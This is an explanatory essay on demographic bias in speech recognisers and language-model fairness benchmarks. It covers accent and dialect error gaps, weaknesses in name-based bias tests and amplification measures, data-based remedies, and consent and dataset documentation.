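Suppose that 98% of the words in a speech test are in a mainstream variety of English and 2% are in another variety. A recogniser has a word error rate (WER) of 5% on the mainstream variety and 35% on the other. Its average is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 35% = 5.6%

A reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the system gets a third of some speakers' words wrong. Suppose the team has time either to halve the errors on the smaller variety or to cut the errors on the mainstream variety by a tenth, but not both.

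| Version | Mainstream | Smaller variety | Average over all words | Average of the two varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 35.0% | 5.60% | 20.00% |
| Smaller variety's errors halved | 5.0% | 17.5% | 5.25% | 11.25% |
| Mainstream errors cut by a tenth | 4.5% | 35.0% | 5.11% | 19.75% |

Cutting the mainstream errors improves the ordinary average by 0.49 points, while halving the smaller variety's errors improves it by 0.35. A team that wants the best score will therefore choose the first option, even though it removes only one error in every 200 words for mainstream speakers and the second would remove 35 in every 200 for speakers of the smaller variety.

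The average error rate can improve even while the service to one group gets much worse. If a new version cut the mainstream error rate to 4.2% and doubled the smaller variety's to 70%, the average would fall to 5.5%. Kolluri and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they pruned Whisper. Its overall error rate fell slightly, while the rate for Black speakers rose.

The team's choice makes some sense because, if the test matches the company's customers, it removes the most errors in total. Weighting the varieties equally, as in the last column, would reverse the choice, but would also give a variety with a hundred speakers as much influence as one with a hundred million. It is more useful to publish both error rates and decide openly how large a gap is acceptable.

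### Have newer recognisers narrowed the gap?

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models and more training data close such gaps without special effort. They ran 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, including systems from OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, on four collections of accented English that their developers had not used for testing. They divided the collections into eight datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the difference in WER between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent, either Mainstream US English or the standard accent of southern England.

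The average gap across the 16 systems ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. In L2-Arctic, which contains speakers of six other languages reading English sentences, the system that did best with Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In a collection from Britain and Ireland, the gap shrank at first but grew again with the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

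Progress was uneven because some newer systems were much worse than older ones. On one set of short sentences, the word error rate (WER) for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's 2023 MMS than with a 2022 version of Whisper. Whisper correctly transcribed a Korean speaker's "Please call Stella", but MMS produced "please costella". Across all pairs of systems in which the newer one did worse, Metzger and colleagues found that WER on the short sentences rose by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 points for speakers of Mainstream US English. But in the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph, the average increases for Korean and Mainstream US English speakers were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.6 points.

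In seven of its eight datasets, the study compares people who learned English as a second language with native speakers. The eighth covers the British Isles. None contains a sample of African American English (AAE), so the results can't show whether the gap between Black and white Americans narrowed over these years.

Using the worst-scoring accent also affects the size of the gaps. If 20 accents all had the same true error rate and each measured rate was typically off by 3 points, the highest of the 20 would come out nearly 6 points too high. This is a concern for the collection that supplies four of the datasets, because its 102 second-language speakers have 21 first languages, or about five people per accent. The one dataset of unscripted speech is weaker still, with 22 samples and a single recording by a member of the research team as the mainstream comparison. These problems affect the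 size of the gap more than its trend, because every system transcribed the same recordings.

The trend has a different weakness, as the 16 systems did not all have the same purpose. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and Carnegie Mellon University built several of the others to reproduce Whisper with open data. Anyone who only wanted English transcripts could have kept using Whisper when MMS came out. Following the best system available at each date would measure progress better. With 16 systems, a correlation also has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate narrowing in the other six datasets. It does show that a newer recogniser is not necessarily better for every accent.

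### Benchmarks as a language policy

Metzger and colleagues blame these results partly on what developers choose to test. The ten technical reports on the 16 systems describe 61 evaluations, of which 12 used a dataset that explicitly accounted for accents. Developers always included mainstream US English, often in several settings, such as telephone calls and audiobooks. The reports on four systems, including MMS, described no accent-aware tests.

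The count of 12 leaves out CORAAL, the collection of interviews with Black speakers that Koenecke and colleagues used. OpenAI tested Whisper on CORAAL, so including racial varieties would bring the count to at least 13. None of the other nine reports lists CORAAL.

Metzger and colleagues think these choices amount to a language policy. Developers' shared habits have much the same effect as a rule about which kinds of English a recogniser must handle, though no regulator or publisher prescribes one. Developers use benchmarks to detect damage as well as to demonstrate improvement. A team that adds languages to a system will rerun the usual tests to check that its English hasn't got worse. The team will notice and can fix a decline in Mainstream US English, but no test will reveal a decline in Nkore-accented English.

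Making a benchmark bigger or adding languages doesn't necessarily help. FLEURS, a multilingual test, used recordings of "native" speakers of each language, and its English is mainstream American. VoxPopuli, also multilingual, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 transcribed hours. That is 1.6%, close to the invented 2% above. When a developer reports one average for the whole collection, a 20-point improvement on those 29 hours changes it by only about 0.3 points. OpenAI reported results for the English part separately, which makes such a change visible.

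The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test whether developers who check accents build systems with smaller gaps, and its examples are mixed. Meta used no accent-aware tests for MMS or for its 2025 system, Omnilingual, and both did worse than older systems on some accents. But accent-aware tests help only with the accents they include. NVIDIA used three such tests for its Canary system, which still had a WER 6.7 points higher than the first Whisper on a set of Nkore-accented sentences. Canary transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty".

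### Tests built to find bias

Many tests for bias in text systems use pairs of sentences that differ only in a word that indicates a person's identity. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) used 8,640 such sentences to test 219 programs that rate the emotion in a text. More than 75% of the programs tended to give higher scores to one race or gender, and for some the difference reached 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 75% figure doesn't show how many programs had a difference large enough to matter.

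*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* surveys tests of this kind. It began with 137 candidates and kept 16 that focused on fairness, had clear documentation and were in use (its abstract gives the number as 24). Nine of the main datasets compare near-identical texts or vary one detail in a controlled way. Six of these include race, while the other three, which test matching pronouns to people, cover only gender.

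A sentence pair isolates the effect of one attribute only if nothing else differs between the sentences, and this is easy to get wrong. The survey illustrates the method by contrasting "I am a Black woman and I love this song" with "I am a White man and I love this song". If a program scores these differently, the difference could come from race, gender or the combination, and separating these effects would take all four combinations of race and gender.

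Another of the survey's examples contrasts "The Black man was aggressive" with "The White man was aggressive". Tests such as CrowS-Pairs check which version a language model assigns a higher probability. But writers mention some people's race more often than others', so one version may score higher because its first three words are more common. A control pair with "calm" in place of "aggressive" would show whether the adjective makes a difference. Field and colleagues call for more work on the strengths and limits of pairs written by crowd workers, and point to *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks that Blodgett and others published in 2021.

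The survey looks for four kinds of bias in the datasets themselves. A dataset may contain groups in unrealistic proportions. Its annotators may have labelled similar content differently depending on the group. Its text may link groups to stereotyped traits. Finally, the software that scores the results may treat groups differently. For the proportions, the survey uses a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

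D = Σ P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here P(a) is a group's share of the dataset and Q(a) is its share of a reference population. Identical distributions score 0. WinoBias, one of the pronoun tests, scores 0.16 because its 40 occupations have equal shares of the sentences, while real occupations differ in size. This is not a defect, since the test needs enough sentences about every job. The similar Winogender test scores 0, but only because the survey compared its pronouns with an equal split rather than a real population, so the two scores are not comparable.

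The survey's analysis of a third test, GAP, contains errors. GAP consists of 8,908 pairs of pronouns and names from Wikipedia, where biographies have about three masculine pronouns for every feminine one, but it was designed to have equal numbers of each. The survey reports that 42.8% of GAP's pronouns are feminine and concludes that a slight male majority remains, but its own figures for "she", "her" and "hers" add up to 50.1%. It also gives GAP a distance score of 3.85. Against a reference population of 25% feminine and 75% masculine, even a dataset with only feminine pronouns would score only log 4 (about 1.39), and an equal split would score 0.14.

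Balancing masculine and feminine pronouns in a test set doesn't make its text neutral. In GAP, words for traits stereotyped as female, such as "caring" and "gentle", occur near feminine pronouns 170 times and near masculine ones 98 times. This imbalance is probably unavoidable in a test that uses real sentences. Tests built from templates avoid it, but their sentences are artificial and repetitive. Winogender's 720 sentences come from 120 templates, so they provide much less independent evidence than 720 unrelated sentences would.

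The survey's check of scoring software also has a problem. The survey used six measures, including sentiment and toxicity, to score WinoBias sentences that fit stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. It found no significant difference between the two groups and concluded that WinoBias's design largely prevents such differences. But in one of its statistical tests, all six p-values are either 0.667 or 1.000. The test produces these values when it compares two numbers with two others, and the lowest p-value it can then produce is 0.333. If the survey ran the test on so few numbers, even a very large difference could not have been significant.

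Even sound versions of these tests can miss bias. According to the survey, a poor result on Winogender is good evidence of bias, but a good result doesn't show that a system is free of it.

### A list of names from 1998

Tests for racial bias often rely on first names. Of the 79 papers on race that Field and colleagues reviewed, 11 took lists of first names from one of three earlier publications. Six of the 11 used the list from the word embedding association test, which measures whether a group's names lie closer to pleasant or unpleasant words.

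Part of that list comes from the 1998 experiment that introduced the Implicit Association Test. Students in an introductory psychology course judged whether names were more likely to belong to Black or white Americans. The researchers chose 50 names for each group, such as Darnell and Latisha for Black Americans and Brandon and Katie for white Americans, and tested 26 people with them. These names therefore reflect the impressions of one group of students, not how many Black or white people had each name.

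Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) reused these names in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early version of the paper on the word embedding test. They dropped the Black names that were too rare in their web text to have reliable vectors, then deleted the same number of white names at random to keep the lists equal in length. They disclosed this and marked the deleted names, but Field and colleagues found that later papers using the list never mention the missing names. The printed list also contains "Tvree", apparently a misspelling of "Tyree", and the misspelled form would be rare in any text.

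The 2016 paper treated the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment in the same way. It used closeness to pleasant words as a substitute for interview invitations. White names were closer to pleasant words than Black names were, with an effect size of 1.50 for one set of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 for a shorter set.

Dropping rare names removes some of the people most likely to have trouble with a system, but rarity still has an effect among the names that remain. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied the test, with the same lists of names, to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained word vectors for each area and compared the test's scores with measures of local racial attitudes. Areas where the vectors showed more anti-Black bias tended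 to have more implicit bias among residents, with a correlation of 0.23.

The apparent cause was how often people in each area tweeted the names. Word vectors tend to place rare words near negative ones, partly because people use positive words more often. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where few Black people live, and measured bias is higher there. When van Loon and colleagues accounted for the names' relative frequency, the link with implicit bias fell to 0.06, and none of the five relationships they examined remained significant.

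They say the bias the test detected was entirely an artefact of the method. This goes a little too far, because the links with openly stated bias and housing segregation were still 0.10 and −0.12, and 214 areas are too few to distinguish links of that size from zero. The study also compares areas, so it doesn't prove that the original result from web text was due only to the rarity of the names. But any test that uses these names should at least check how common they are.

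Recent studies have extended the old lists or replaced them. *AgentFairBench* uses 30 names, including Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal from the résumé experiment, which chose names by how strongly they were associated with one race in Massachusetts birth certificates. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, takes its names from the large experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who added first names from speeding ticket records and surnames from the 2010 census. Its white surnames include Stoltzfus, Yoder and Hostetler, which are strongly associated with white Americans because they are common among the Amish and Mennonites. A model might therefore also take the applicant to be rural or religious.

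*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* drew its names from the voter records of six Southern states, which link more than 136,000 first names to race. It took the 1,000 most frequent names for each group and kept those that language models separated most clearly by race. This makes the racial signal strong, but the results may overstate the effect of ordinary names.

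Newer lists also differ from one another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared three lists published between 2018 and 2023 and found no name that appeared in all three for any group. The list based on voter records shared no Black names with the other two. Its Black men's names include Jamarcus and Tyquan, but also Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa and may suggest an immigrant. Two audits can therefore both report results for "Black names" without testing any of the same names.

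### What a sound test reports

A sound test includes a result for every group and the number of speakers tested in each. In a test of 1,000 speakers, a variety with a 2% share has 20 speakers. If their individual word error rates (WER) have a standard deviation of 15 points, a measured WER of 35% for the group has a margin of error of about 7 points. With 200 speakers, the margin would be about 2 points. Developers who want to measure a small group accurately therefore have to recruit more of its speakers than a representative sample would contain. They can still calculate a representative average by weighting the results.

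The report should also give the number of comparisons, because each one can produce a false alarm. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* made 2,964 comparisons across 19 models, 39 tasks and four minority groups, and corrected for that number. The form of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* notes that in the audit with 36 planned comparisons, the choice between rating and ranking applicants affected the results about as much as their demographic group did.

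A test that uses names needs to show that no single name produces the result. *AgentFairBench* does this by repeating its analysis with each name left out in turn and reporting the range of results.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search software, discloses its weaknesses in unusual detail. The labels on the 60 names it tested describe associations, not anyone's identity, and it did not control for how common the names are. One comparison found no evidence that changing a name affects the software more than changing a number or an invented word, but it had only five pairs per condition, and the paper notes that this result doesn't rule out an effect. The paper also reports that nearly half of the "people" in one of its datasets were mistakes by the software used to find names.

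Finally, test designers should explain how they decided who belongs to each group. Field and colleagues found that none of the three most common sources of data on race (names, identity words in templates, and tweets sorted by census data) records how people describe themselves. "Black" in a table of results may mean that speakers identified themselves as Black, that a program classified their vocabulary as typical of certain neighbourhoods, or that psychology students in 1998 judged that a name sounded Black.

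## Does changing the data close the gap?

Better training data usually narrows the gap between groups, but the best-documented attempts haven't closed it. Teams at Google, Amazon and the University of Colorado each changed how a speech recogniser learned from different groups' speech. In each team's main result, more than half of the relative difference in error rates remained.

### What each explanation predicts

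The simplest explanation for a gap is that the training data contain too little from one group, or show the group mainly in stereotyped contexts. If this is the only cause, the gap should disappear once developers add enough good examples.

Learning methods can also enlarge a skew in the data. A program trained to make as few mistakes as possible does better by guessing the more common answer whenever the evidence is unclear. Better data would help here too, but two learning methods applied to the same data could leave gaps of different sizes.

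Developers also make choices when they deploy a model, such as the score at which a post goes to a moderator. If one of these choices causes the gap, new training data may not close it, while a new threshold could close it without retraining.

Finally, an accurate record of an unequal society contains the inequality. Suppose a company has promoted few women because its managers preferred men. A program trained on the company's promotion records will learn to favor men, even if the records are complete and correct. To avoid this, the company would have to train the program on something else, such as how well people did their jobs.

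| Explanation | Prediction if developers change only the data |
|---|---|
| Skewed data | The gap closes once every group is well represented |
| Learning methods | The gap shrinks, and what remains depends on the method |
| Choices at deployment | The gap stays until developers change how they use the model |
| Unequal social conditions | A more accurate record leaves the gap in place |

A system can have all these problems at once. An experiment that changes only the data therefore shows how much of a gap that change can remove, but not what causes the rest.

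### Do models exaggerate the skew in their data?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from programs that label photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used a collection of about 60,000 photos labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For each of 212 activities they calculated men's share:

b = photos showing a man / (photos showing a man + photos showing a woman)

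Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photos, but only 16% of those whom the trained program labelled as cooking in new photos. To summarise such changes, the researchers took the gender that each activity favoured in training and averaged

amplification = share in the predictions − share in the training data

The average amplification was 5.0 percentage points for activities, and 3.6 for objects in a second collection, COCO. It rose to 7.2 points for activities where one gender had at least a 70% share in the training data. Some changes were much larger. For example, men's share of people serving food or drink fell from 40% to 12%. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average describes an overall tendency.

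An example shows how a program can gain accuracy this way. Suppose 33 of 100 cooking photos show men, and half of the photos of each gender are too unclear to tell whether the person is a man or a woman. The program gets the most photos right by answering "woman" for every unclear one. It labels only 16 or 17 people as men, and gets about 83 of the 100 right. If it instead answered "man" for a random third of the unclear photos, it would match the true share of men but get only about 78 right.

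Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification without changing the data. They adjusted the program's final predictions to keep each activity's gender ratio within 5 percentage points of its ratio in the training data. This cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, though, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%.

The measure itself has serious flaws, as Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification*. It treats an object as male if men are more than half of the people photographed with it. In COCO, men are 56% of the people photographed with ovens, but about 71% of the people overall, so ovens are in fact associated with women. When the program labelled even fewer people near ovens as men, it strengthened that association, and the measure recorded a fall in bias. Wang and Russakovsky instead compare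 how often a man and an oven appear together with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

P(man and oven) = 0.0103, but P(man) × P(oven) = 0.0129

The original measure also doesn't show whether the errors are in predicting gender or objects. Men's share of people photographed with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, mainly because the program got gender wrong. It labelled too many of the people near keyboards as men, and it found too few keyboards in photos of men.

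A setting chosen after training accounted for nearly all of the average amplification measured for objects, which weakens the original finding more than any other result does. The program labelled 75.6% of the people in COCO as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold for answering "man" until the two shares matched, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own remedy had reduced it only to 0.021. Individual objects may still not have matched their data, since increases and decreases can cancel out in the average.

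According to simulations in *DPA* (2024), the corrected measure is always zero when the dataset is balanced, however skewed the predictions are. A developer who balanced a dataset to fix bias would therefore get a perfect score even if the model was still biased. DPA, a newer measure, avoids this problem by using predictability, as *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) explains in its review of bias measures. The same review reports that LIC, a measure for image captions, can give inconsistent results depending on which software encodes the sentences.

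More recent systems still exaggerate men's share of male-dominated jobs. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) examined images that models generated from job titles. Men appeared in 93.0% of the images for male-dominated jobs, 22.5% for female-dominated jobs and 68.3% for jobs without a strong stereotype. The first figure is higher than men's share of those jobs in American and global employment figures. But the models learned from pictures and captions. If women make up a smaller share of builders in photographs than on building sites, the models could have copied that skew without enlarging it.

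### The same tweets, different programs

If the training data alone determined bias, programs trained on the same data should show the same amount of it. The 2018 competition for programs that rate emotion in tweets looks like a good test, because every team received the same labelled tweets. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* covers 219 entries from 50 teams and gives these counts for sentences that differed only in a first name:

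| Rating | Higher with African American names | Higher with white names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive feeling overall | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most entries gave African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and lower scores for joy. The organisers' simple program, which used only the individual words in the shared tweets, showed the opposite pattern on every rating except joy, but its scores for the two sets of names hardly differed.

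This suggests that most of the racial pattern didn't come from the shared tweets. Many teams also used word vectors, lists of emotional words or further collections of tweets. But their learning methods differed too, so the results can't separate the effect of the methods from that of the extra data. The simple program is also an imperfect baseline, because it uses only individual words, so a name missing from its training data can't affect its output. The competition shows that cleaning one dataset may achieve little if a system also learns from others, but it is much weaker evidence that algorithms caused the bias.

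An entry with no significant difference wasn't necessarily fair. In the gender tests for anger, the scores of such entries shifted by about 0.04 on average when the gender changed, sometimes up and sometimes down. The scores of entries that consistently favoured one gender shifted less, by at most about 0.02 on average. Many of the supposedly unbiased entries were erratic, and most of them also rated ordinary tweets poorly.

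### Equal hours of Irish

Irish has no spoken standard, so a recogniser's developers can't treat one dialect as normal and add the others later. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of giving the three main dialects equal shares of the training data. They trained 12 recognisers on different mixtures, starting from a model already trained on speech in many languages. The table gives word error rates (WER) for six of the mixtures.

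| Training recordings | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours of each dialect | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| The same, plus 30 hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| The same, plus 30 hours of Munster | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| 46 hours of each dialect | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |
| 46 hours of each, without Ulster | 46.1% | 28.0% | 22.8% |
| 46 hours of each, without Connacht | 29.4% | 30.5% | 24.3% |

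With equal hours of training data from each dialect, Ulster speakers always had the most errors and Munster speakers the fewest. Nearly tripling the data greatly improved recognition for everyone but only narrowed the gap between Ulster and Munster from 6.7 points to 6.3.

The composition of the data still mattered a lot. Leaving out Ulster recordings raised Ulster speakers' WER by 20 points, while leaving out Connacht recordings raised Connacht speakers' by only 7. Connacht lies between the other two regions, and its speakers seem to benefit from their neighbours' recordings much more than Ulster speakers do. Equal hours of recordings therefore gave the dialects unequal amounts of useful training material.

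The result is good evidence against equal shares as a remedy, but other changes to the data might still close the gap. Adding 30 hours of Ulster speech to the smaller collection reduced the difference between Ulster and Munster to 5.2 points, and Lonergan and colleagues plan to collect more. The gap may also have causes other than the dialect's distance from the others. The test recordings totalled just 2.5 hours, so a few Ulster speakers who were hard to understand could have raised the average.

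A collection of African American English (AAE) could have the same problem, since AAE also varies by region. Many hours of recordings from Rochester might do little for speakers in Princeville, where the commercial recognisers of 2020 made almost twice as many errors as in Rochester.

### Finding AAE in voice queries

Google had plenty of recordings of short spoken queries but few that it knew to be in AAE. Of the recordings that people had transcribed, 5% came from southern states, and a classifier labelled only 2% of those as AAE. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find more AAE recordings.

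The researchers trained the classifier on about 43 hours of AAE from CORAAL and YouTube, along with recordings of other American speech. They ran it on queries from southern states and the 70 largest metropolitan areas, and selected about 8.4 million that it scored as AAE. A larger recogniser transcribed these queries, and the researchers continued training the ordinary recogniser on them. The table shows the results on their main test. The relative gap is the difference between the two error rates divided by the mainstream rate.

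| Added AAE queries | WER, mainstream | WER, AAE | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Both sources | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Large metropolitan areas only | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Southern states only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |

Using both sources cut the relative gap by about 38% without making recognition of mainstream speech worse. The recogniser made one fewer mistake in every 200 words of AAE. That is a real gain from data the company already had, but it is smaller than the percentage suggests.

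The southern queries alone produced the smallest gap, but the system made slightly more errors for AAE speakers than it did with both sources, and more errors for mainstream speakers than before. A company that judged the versions only by the gap would have chosen this one, even though it was worse for both groups.

The improvement was also smaller on a second test, which used recordings from the large metropolitan areas. The relative gap fell from 53.5% to 45.4%, a 15% reduction, and mainstream WER rose from 4.3% to 4.4%. On short phrases that occurred in both kinds of speech, the gap fell by almost half. This suggests that the recogniser had become better at the sounds of AAE, not just at predicting its words.

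The classifier selected both the training and the test recordings, so the results apply to speech that it labels as AAE. It identified 94.7% of the AAE in a checked sample of 100 queries, but only 37.1% in another checked sample of 200 and 30.6% in a larger set. Speakers it misses may have gained less, and Garg and colleagues recommend tests that don't rely on it.

### More examples, or a label?

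Amazon compared two remedies for its voice assistant. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) looked for postal areas where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, and chose the category with the largest drop in the recogniser's confidence. They don't name the category, so the results can't be read as a racial gap. Speakers in these 431 areas supplied 0.8% of the training data.

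Raising that share to 9.0% cut the relative gap in WER from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers also left the data unchanged and gave the recogniser an extra input indicating whether a speaker came from one of these areas, which cut the gap to 38.5%. Doing both left a gap of 40.0%, no better than using the extra input alone.

A label therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in the group's share of the data. The recogniser had apparently already learned something useful about these speakers' language, but couldn't use it well without a label to indicate when it applied. This is probably the clearest result against a purely data-based explanation, although it comes from one fairly small model. In all three versions, the other speakers' error rate rose by 1.6% of its earlier value, which also slightly narrows the relative gap.

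A drawback of the label is that the company has to infer a user's group from their location. The label will also be wrong for some people, since up to a quarter of an area's residents may not belong to the group.

Dheram and colleagues also found that transcribers disagreed more often about speech from the worse-served areas, a problem that extra recordings may not solve. Three people independently transcribed each test recording, and all three disagreed on 26.2% of the recordings from those areas, compared with 16.9% of the others. If transcribers are less familiar with a group's speech, adding recordings will also add faulty transcripts, and some of the measured errors may be the transcribers' own.

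### When another program reads the transcript

Transcription errors can lead to wrong judgments about the speaker. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied this in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, using recordings of online mathematics tutors. Whisper transcribed the lessons, and a second model searched the transcripts for teaching techniques, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Coaches used the results to help tutors improve.

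The main comparison covered 18 Black and 16 white tutors, matched on factors such as recording quality and approximate age. People who read accurate transcripts found the techniques in 27% of Black tutors' utterances and 23% of white tutors'. With Whisper's transcripts, the second model found them in about 20% of both groups' utterances. A coach using these results would therefore have seen no difference, even though the Black tutors had probably done slightly better.

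The researchers then retrained Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from Black tutors and the same number from white tutors. The equal mixture makes this a test of suitable, balanced data, although the paper's summary describes it as training on Black speech.

| Measure | Black tutors, before | Black tutors, after | White tutors, before | White tutors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 44% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
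| Accuracy in finding techniques (F1, maximum 1) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The relative gap in WER fell from 37% to 26%. On a related measure that limits the effect of very long errors, retraining helped both groups, and the extra benefit for Black tutors wasn't statistically significant. The study is too small to establish exactly how much the gap narrowed.

The effect on the second model depends on the metric. The model ended up more accurate for Black tutors by F1, which gives each technique equal weight, however rare. When every utterance counts equally, the odds of a mistake were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors, down from 1.50, and the remaining difference was borderline statistically significant.

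The training and test utterances came from the same pool of tutors, so Whisper may have learned some individual voices, and the benefit for a newly hired tutor could be smaller. Ezema and colleagues also tried training the second model on both accurate transcripts and Whisper's faulty ones, to help it handle the errors. Its F1 score rose by 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for white tutors, so the gap narrowed mostly because results for white tutors got worse.

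### Changing text

Developers can balance gender in a text collection without gathering more text. A program copies each sentence and swaps the gendered words, so that "The nurse said she was tired" also appears as "The nurse said he was tired". If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she" and 10 use "he", the enlarged collection has 100 of each. This weakens the association between nurses and women in the data used to train a model.

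Swapping pronouns does not remove other stereotypes. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that describes a nurse as "kind and nurturing" and an engineer as "assertive and ambitious". If the training text contains those descriptions, the swapped text still pairs them with the same jobs. The method also produces some false sentences, such as one about a man giving birth. In Spanish, the program also has to change articles and adjectives.

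The enlarged collection is deliberately less accurate as a record of who does which job, so developers shouldn't rely on it for a model that answers questions about employment.

How a model learns from its examples matters for text too. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* compared ways of training models to control gender stereotypes, and concluded that supervised training on examples succeeded where training on preferences failed. It also cites Wan and Chang (2024), who found that prompt instructions were unreliable.

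Race has no equivalent of the pronoun swap used for gender. Replacing Emily with Lakisha changes who a text is about, but leaves it in Mainstream US English. Rule-based software can rewrite sentences in African American English (AAE), but AAE speakers found such text only moderately natural, so a model might learn a distorted version of the dialect. Another option is to change the labels, since annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

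Developers could instead keep more of the AAE that people have already written. Deas and colleagues found that most filters favour mainstream text, but counting what a filter removes doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trained on the removed text. To test that, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of filtered and less filtered text. They would also need to train each model several times, because Wang and Russakovsky warn that a different random starting point can change a model's fairness much more than its accuracy.

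An experiment that adds African American English (AAE) to the training data should separately test how well a model understands AAE and how it judges people who write it. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models predicted AAE better but showed stronger stereotypes about those people. Adding AAE could have the same mixed result, particularly if much of it comes from song lyrics and mockery.

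### Whose decision is it to collect more?

Recordings that improve speech recognition for AAE can also be used to train a program to detect who speaks it. Google trained its classifier on only about 43 hours of AAE. Someone who agrees to help improve dictation may not want the same recording to help an employer or the police classify callers by dialect, so consent should cover particular uses as well as the recording itself.

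Google anonymised the queries it searched, which protects speakers' identities but gives speakers no say in whether software classifies their dialect or what a company builds with the result. Individual consent also has limits, because many people share a dialect. A few hundred volunteers can supply enough speech to build a detector that works on millions of others who never agreed to it.

In their study of people who produce language datasets, Cunningham and colleagues argue for community consent as well as diverse data. They use the term "diversity-washing" for efforts that make a dataset look more representative without changing who has control. For example, a company could generate artificial African American English (AAE) to meet a target without asking any AAE speakers whether they wanted the product or recognised the language. They also cite DataWorks, a community-based project that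 instead involved people in annotating AAE datasets.

Their own evidence comes from a survey of 47 American practitioners and a discussion with five. Participants described conflicts between commercial aims and commitments to fairness. The sample was unusual, with 20 Black respondents and an average age of 29. The survey asked about opinions and working practices, so it can't show whether datasets made with communities produce smaller gaps. The case for involving communities rests partly on their right to decide, which they would have even if a company could get equal accuracy without them.

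Whoever owns the recordings decides how they are used later. A company can usually reuse them for a product the speakers never heard of, within the terms they accepted. A university or community body that owns them can license them for one purpose and refuse another, and it can charge for access and spend the money on the speakers' behalf. But members of a community body may disagree with each other, and no single organisation represents everyone who speaks AAE.

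People also need to be able to refuse to provide voice samples without losing access to the service. Most participants in Liang and Wassink's survey were willing to do so, but a sizeable minority may not be. Deleting a recording later is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't change a model already trained on that recording.

When people refuse to contribute data, the dataset can become less representative, and the system may then work less well for them. That is a real disadvantage if the system is a dictation tool, but some people might reasonably prefer that software that monitors phone calls work poorly on their speech.

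### Do data statements and datasheets help?

A developer who reuses a dataset can't correct a shortage of AAE without knowing about it. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe a language dataset so that others can judge where it is suitable. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) reviews and revises the idea. The original long form has nine parts, including why the makers chose the material, which language varieties it contains and who the speakers were. A short form summarises this for papers that use the dataset.

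Datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed, have a similar purpose but apply to any kind of data. They are named after the documents that accompany electronic components, and they cover a dataset's design in detail for expert readers. Data statements are based partly on how medical and social researchers describe their participants, so they focus more on the people whose language is in the dataset. Model cards document a finished model and how its performance varies.

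A useful data statement for an interview collection such as CORAAL would give the towns, the years and the recording equipment as well as the speakers' race. A researcher could then see before running any test that Princeville's tapes might distort a comparison. A data statement for a corpus of billions of web pages would be much less informative, because the corpus's makers don't know who wrote most of the pages.

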